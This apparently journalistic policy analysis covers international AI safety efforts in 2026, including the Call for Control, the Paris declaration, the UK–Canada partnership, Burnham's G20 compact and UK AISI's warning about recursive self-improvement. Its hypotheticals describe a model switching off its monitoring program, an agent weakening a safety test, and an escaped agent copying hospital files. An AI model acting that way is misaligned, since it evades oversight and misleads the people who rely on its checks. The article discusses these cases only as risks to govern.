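Political leaders and heads of AI companies discussed the risks at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind wanted a coalition led by the United States, an idea Carney reportedly accepted. That depended on the US government wanting to lead its allies. By the end of September, Trump had instead agreed to a dialogue with China and an accord with six American companies, neither of which gives the other G7 governments a role.

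Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, also brought together ministers from like-minded countries on 18 September to strengthen cooperation on AI safety. Three days later Carney signed the Call for Control at the United Nations.

At a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned members that the technology could endanger everyone, the Associated Press reported. The council can make decisions that bind every UN member, which no AI summit can do. But Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto them, so the council could not restrain American or Chinese developers against their own government's wishes.

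In his speech to the General Assembly that month, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. He wanted a single set of global principles and standards that would give governments the transparency and access they need to keep AI development safe. He also announced a partnership with the United States that month to use AI to defend critical infrastructure, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*.

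### The Call for Control

Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, as well as Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Canada and Germany are the only G7 countries on the list. Signatories from outside Europe and North America include Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Britain, France, India, Japan, the United States and China are not on the list.

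The leaders want companies to test their models before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They call on governments to develop common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and help every region get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. They also want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold.

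If governments agreed on a test for whether a model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help, the institution could call a meeting within days of a new model passing it. Governments could then decide whether to ask for a delay or warn their hospitals and power companies. Without the institution, some governments might learn about the model from the developer's announcement. But governments failed to set any such threshold after Seoul and have not agreed on one since, and the Call for Control does not propose one.

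The leaders call testing before release "mandatory", but they ask companies to do it and do not promise to pass laws. A company can adopt a strict rule for itself and later change it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The European Commission can already fine developers that break the EU's rules, but Canada cannot.

The signatories also set no deadline, and exploring an institution does not oblige them to create it. Solomon seems to want faster progress. According to Global News, he said on 3 December that Canada urgently needs a global safety board.

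### The Paris declaration of November 2026

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people, some by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists leaders from Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, along with the US Treasury secretary. Altman, Amodei, the head of Mistral and Yoshua Bengio also took part.

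Fewer governments signed the resulting declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, along with four civil society organisations, one of them Bengio's LawZero. Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United States were not on the list when Carney's office updated it that evening. Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers were also missing, but the declaration is still open for others to sign.

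Burnham took part remotely. He offered UK AISI's expertise and spoke about his plans for the G20, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical exchanges but stressed that countries could oversee models in different ways.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They want to build on the work of the institutes' network. They also agreed to publish their evaluation results, except sensitive findings, in a standard format in a shared public repository.

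The repository could be the most useful part. At present, two developers that test whether their models help with making a nerve agent may each report a single reassuring figure. A standard format could also require them to state how many attempts they made, whether the safeguards were on and who graded the answers. An official in Nairobi or Ottawa could then see whether the two figures measured the same thing. This matters because, in the network's joint tests, the choice of AI judge alone changed the scores considerably. But signatories decide for themselves which findings are too sensitive to publish, and these may often include the results that worry them most.

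According to ABC Color, developers also agreed to publish their models' capabilities and known risks, let qualified outsiders examine the models, and set up ways to shut them down. Governments plan to give whistleblowers secure channels for reporting dangers without retaliation. They also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. If an American AI agent damaged a Canadian hospital's computers, for instance, the hospital would want to know whether it could sue the developer, the company that ran the agent, or both.

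The signatories promised stronger early warnings and reporting on incidents, and will study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation on them. Libnanews noted that Macron's office gave no timetable for carrying out the declaration and specified no penalties for breaking it. The signatories also did not say how quickly a company must report an incident or when it must shut down a model.

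The signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise, and this passage could have more effect than the rest. Canada has no such standards for frontier developers, so for now the promise adds little there. But the Canadian government could recognise an existing code, such as the EU's code of practice, without first writing its own. The companies that made the promise would then have to follow that code in Canada or openly break their word, even before Parliament passed a law.

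Macron's office presented the declaration as the first to combine companies' commitments to a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. That claim is generous, because governments and companies had already agreed on a joint text about testing at Bletchley. The new declaration is more specific about what developers should publish. However, some developers have not yet fulfilled older promises, such as the safety framework that Mistral promised in Seoul.

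### The partnership between Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada first announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit and six months before Canada launched its own institute. The partnership was meant to support joint research and let staff move between the two countries. In 2025 they signed a wider partnership on growth and innovation. On 13 October 2026, three weeks after Carney signed the Call for Control, which Britain had not signed, they renewed their cooperation on AI security.

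In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the governments undertake to work together on three subjects:

- **Standards.** They will collaborate on compatible security standards, so that one country can recognise practices that the other has approved. They will also identify where common international standards are most needed.
- **Information.** They will share more about AI security and how to make their societies more resilient. For sensitive reports they will use the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.
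- **Technical work.** They will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, new risks and methods of evaluation.

The governments only promise to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Canada would probably gain more from these, because UK AISI regularly tests unreleased American models and Canada's institute does not. A Canadian researcher who spent six months with the British testers could learn how they find weaknesses that a published report may leave out. The 2024 plan already included staff exchanges, so a promise to explore them two years later is not much of an advance.

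Better information could help Britain and Canada deal with incidents that cross borders. If UK AISI learned that an escaped agent had copied files from a hospital in Toronto, it would have an established way to warn Ottawa. But the partnership does not require developers to report anything, so UK AISI relies on companies to give it information voluntarily, and it might need the developer's permission to pass on details. The partnership also has no published budget or deadline.

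The work on standards is most clearly connected to the Manchester Compact, since UK AISI is drafting standards for other governments to discuss. Canadian officials could influence a draft before the rest of the G20 sees it, which they could not easily do once leaders start negotiating. For example, they could ask that a company tell every affected country about an incident, rather than only its own government.

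### What Burnham wants from the G20

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said that the world was close to a dangerous point at which AI might improve itself without human direction, and he called for an urgent international agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

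1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public are informed.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

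Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to write software for its next model, and the unreleased model switches off a program that monitors its work. Under the first guardrail, staff should notice and be able to stop it. The company should tell the government promptly, and outside experts should be able to check whether the fix works. At present, how much of this happens depends largely on the company and the laws where it operates.

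The guardrails are still principles, much like those governments already endorsed in the G20 and at Bletchley. The compact will add something new if it settles matters such as how soon a company must report an incident, who chooses the independent experts and what happens if they find a serious problem.

The table compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Canada | Britain | Independent testing | Serious incidents | Deadline |
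|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Signed | Not on the published list | Companies should accept it before releasing a model | Governments should share reports | None |
| UK–Canada partnership, 13 October 2026 | Partner | Partner | The governments will explore coordinated evaluations | The governments will share more information | None |
| Paris declaration of November 2026 | Signed | Not on the list of 9 November | Developers will let qualified experts examine models | Signatories will improve reporting and study an international mechanism | None |
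| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November 2026 | G20 member | Host | Experts should be able to check how developers manage risks | Developers should report quickly | Summit of 27–28 November 2027 |

Burnham also had a domestic reason for urgency. A cyberattack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and he said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not yet established who was responsible. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham gave no breakdown of these reports, and the increase may partly reflect victims becoming quicker to suspect AI.

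The cybersecurity bill before Parliament would require organisations such as hospitals and energy companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In his second guardrail, Burnham asks developers to report quickly too, but his government has not yet decided whether to require this by law.

### UK AISI's letter

Burnham's main evidence was a letter dated 29 November from UK AISI's two directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They told him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quoted the passage in which they described themselves as "highly uncertain" about this. They wrote more firmly that current safeguard techniques have significant limitations, and that no reliable evidence shows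 these will be adequate for much more capable systems.

The directors were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops a more capable one, which then develops the next. They cited data from the companies, according to the Russian business magazine Inc. Russia (2026). At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work in 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs AI agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

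These figures show a rapid change in how the companies work, but they are weaker evidence of how fast AI is improving. An agent can spend many hours on an experiment that produces no new knowledge. The directors also acknowledged that the companies produced much of the data themselves. Anthropic had not yet recorded any fully autonomous development of new models. The directors added that shortages of computing power and training data, and AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress.

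The letter's most practical warning applies even without full automation. If AI agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave some of the checking to other AI systems. A mistake those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models. For example, an agent might weaken a safety test to make it run faster, and staff might rely on that test for months.

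De Zoete and Burnikell also pointed out that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. The Call for Control asks for tests before "deployment", which usually means making a model available to customers, so a company could comply and still use an untested model to build its successor. Governments therefore have a good reason to include internal use in any agreement.

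UK AISI plans to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. They will cover how companies monitor frontier models, what they disclose about automated research and how they manage risk. The standards will be voluntary, but governments could later write them into laws or contracts. They would also give G20 officials more specific proposals to debate than the principle that humans should remain in control, which hardly anyone disputes.

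### What the companies would accept

On the day Burnham spoke, Amodei and OpenAI both published proposals to restrain frontier AI. Amodei wants companies to assess an advanced model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, and governments could block a model they judged unsafe. He also suggested that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

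This is more specific than Burnham's plan, whose guardrails include neither a power to block a model nor a waiting period. A delay of 60 to 90 days would give testers far longer than the few days they often get now. But a company could use its previous model for research in the meantime, so the rule would slow self-improvement without stopping it. Amodei has an interest in rules that bind his competitors as well as Anthropic. He said that Anthropic had delayed a stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

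OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as safeguards improve. The first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model does. OpenAI suggested comparing models using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the inverse of the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to each correct next piece of text. If a model gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8. If that probability improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Developers can calculate perplexity with little computing power, but to compare models fairly they must use the same text and divide it in the same way. A model can also become more dangerous without predicting ordinary text any better, for instance when its developer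 trains it to use hacking tools. Perplexity could therefore serve as an early signal, but governments would need other tests to decide whether a model was safe.

OpenAI also said that its own pause had hurt it, which is why it wants common standards that would let a developer be careful without falling behind its rivals. Two leading developers now say they want rules for everyone, so Burnham could ask both to follow UK AISI's standards while governments negotiate. That would show whether the standards work, and whether the companies still support them when they interfere with a release.

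The American politicians Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders want to go much further and have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Amodei opposes a ban or a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build superintelligence first. His argument may persuade the US government, but it makes cooperation with China harder.

### The obstacles

Most frontier developers are American, so the compact would achieve little without US cooperation. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The White House had also just interrupted UK AISI's access to new models, and so could make the institute's work difficult if Burnham pressed too hard.

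Trump's officials are open to some forms of cooperation. His Treasury secretary joined Macron's meeting in November and wants to exchange safety practices and incident warnings with China. Washington would accept a compact that asked for these exchanges more easily than one with an international regulator. The American companies' accord also provides for external auditors, so Burnham could propose that the auditors report on some of the questions that UK AISI's standards cover.

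China has its own reasons to support human control, which Xi called for in November. Independent checks would be more difficult. Experts who examined an unreleased Chinese model might see work that Beijing considers a state secret, and UK AISI belongs to a government that shares intelligence with Washington. The US government would be just as unlikely to let Chinese experts into OpenAI. As a compromise, each country could appoint its own experts, who would follow a common method and publish their main findings, but each would have to trust the other's experts.

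The other G20 members want different things. At the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed his own global compact on AI. He wanted human oversight, safety by design, transparency and a ban on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism, according to Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*. His list is close enough to Burnham's to make India a natural partner. But India also wants affordable access to AI, and may expect rich countries to offer it in exchange for support on safety.

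G20 leaders normally adopt texts by consensus, so one government can weaken or block a passage. But when the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, the other members published a declaration anyway. Burnham could try the same if Trump refused to take part, but a safety compact without the United States would leave out the government with the most power over frontier developers.

Time is the other problem. At the rate UK AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete would grow almost sixfold in the year before the Manchester summit. Burnham has accepted that the world cannot wait until then. Leaders may agree to some measures earlier, in Miami or at the AI summit in Geneva, but each meeting has a different host with its own priorities.

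### All of the G20 or a coalition of the willing

Britain could seek a compact that every G20 member accepts, or start with the governments that are ready to go further. A G20-wide compact would include the United States and China, along with India, Brazil and other large countries that are not on the lists for the Call for Control or the Paris declaration. If it required companies to report serious incidents within a few days, for example, developers in San Francisco and Hangzhou would face the same expectation. But a text that every member can accept may contain no such deadline.

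A coalition of the willing could set one more easily. Its members could also share incident reports and recognise one another's test results. Only six of the G20's 19 countries signed either of the autumn's two texts: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, South Africa and Turkey. Britain would add the most experienced public testers. The European Union, itself a G20 member, could add the power to fine companies. But the coalition could not order an American or Chinese developer to hold back a model it used only at home.

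Some British politicians want to go further, including Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, who called for a new multinational treaty on the regulated and safe development of superintelligence. A Cabinet Office spokesperson responded by pointing to UK AISI's funding and its work with industry, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A treaty would be more likely than a political promise to survive a change of government, but governments could hardly negotiate and ratify one before the Manchester summit.

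Burnham could start with a coalition and still seek agreement at the G20. Britain, Canada and the EU could begin using a common incident form and UK AISI's standards in early 2027, and invite others to join. By November they would know which parts companies had followed and what it had cost them, and could ask the whole G20 to adopt the parts that worked. If Trump or Xi refused, the smaller group would still have its own arrangements. But the United States and China might see a finished text as something others had written for them, so British officials would need to consult both from the beginning.
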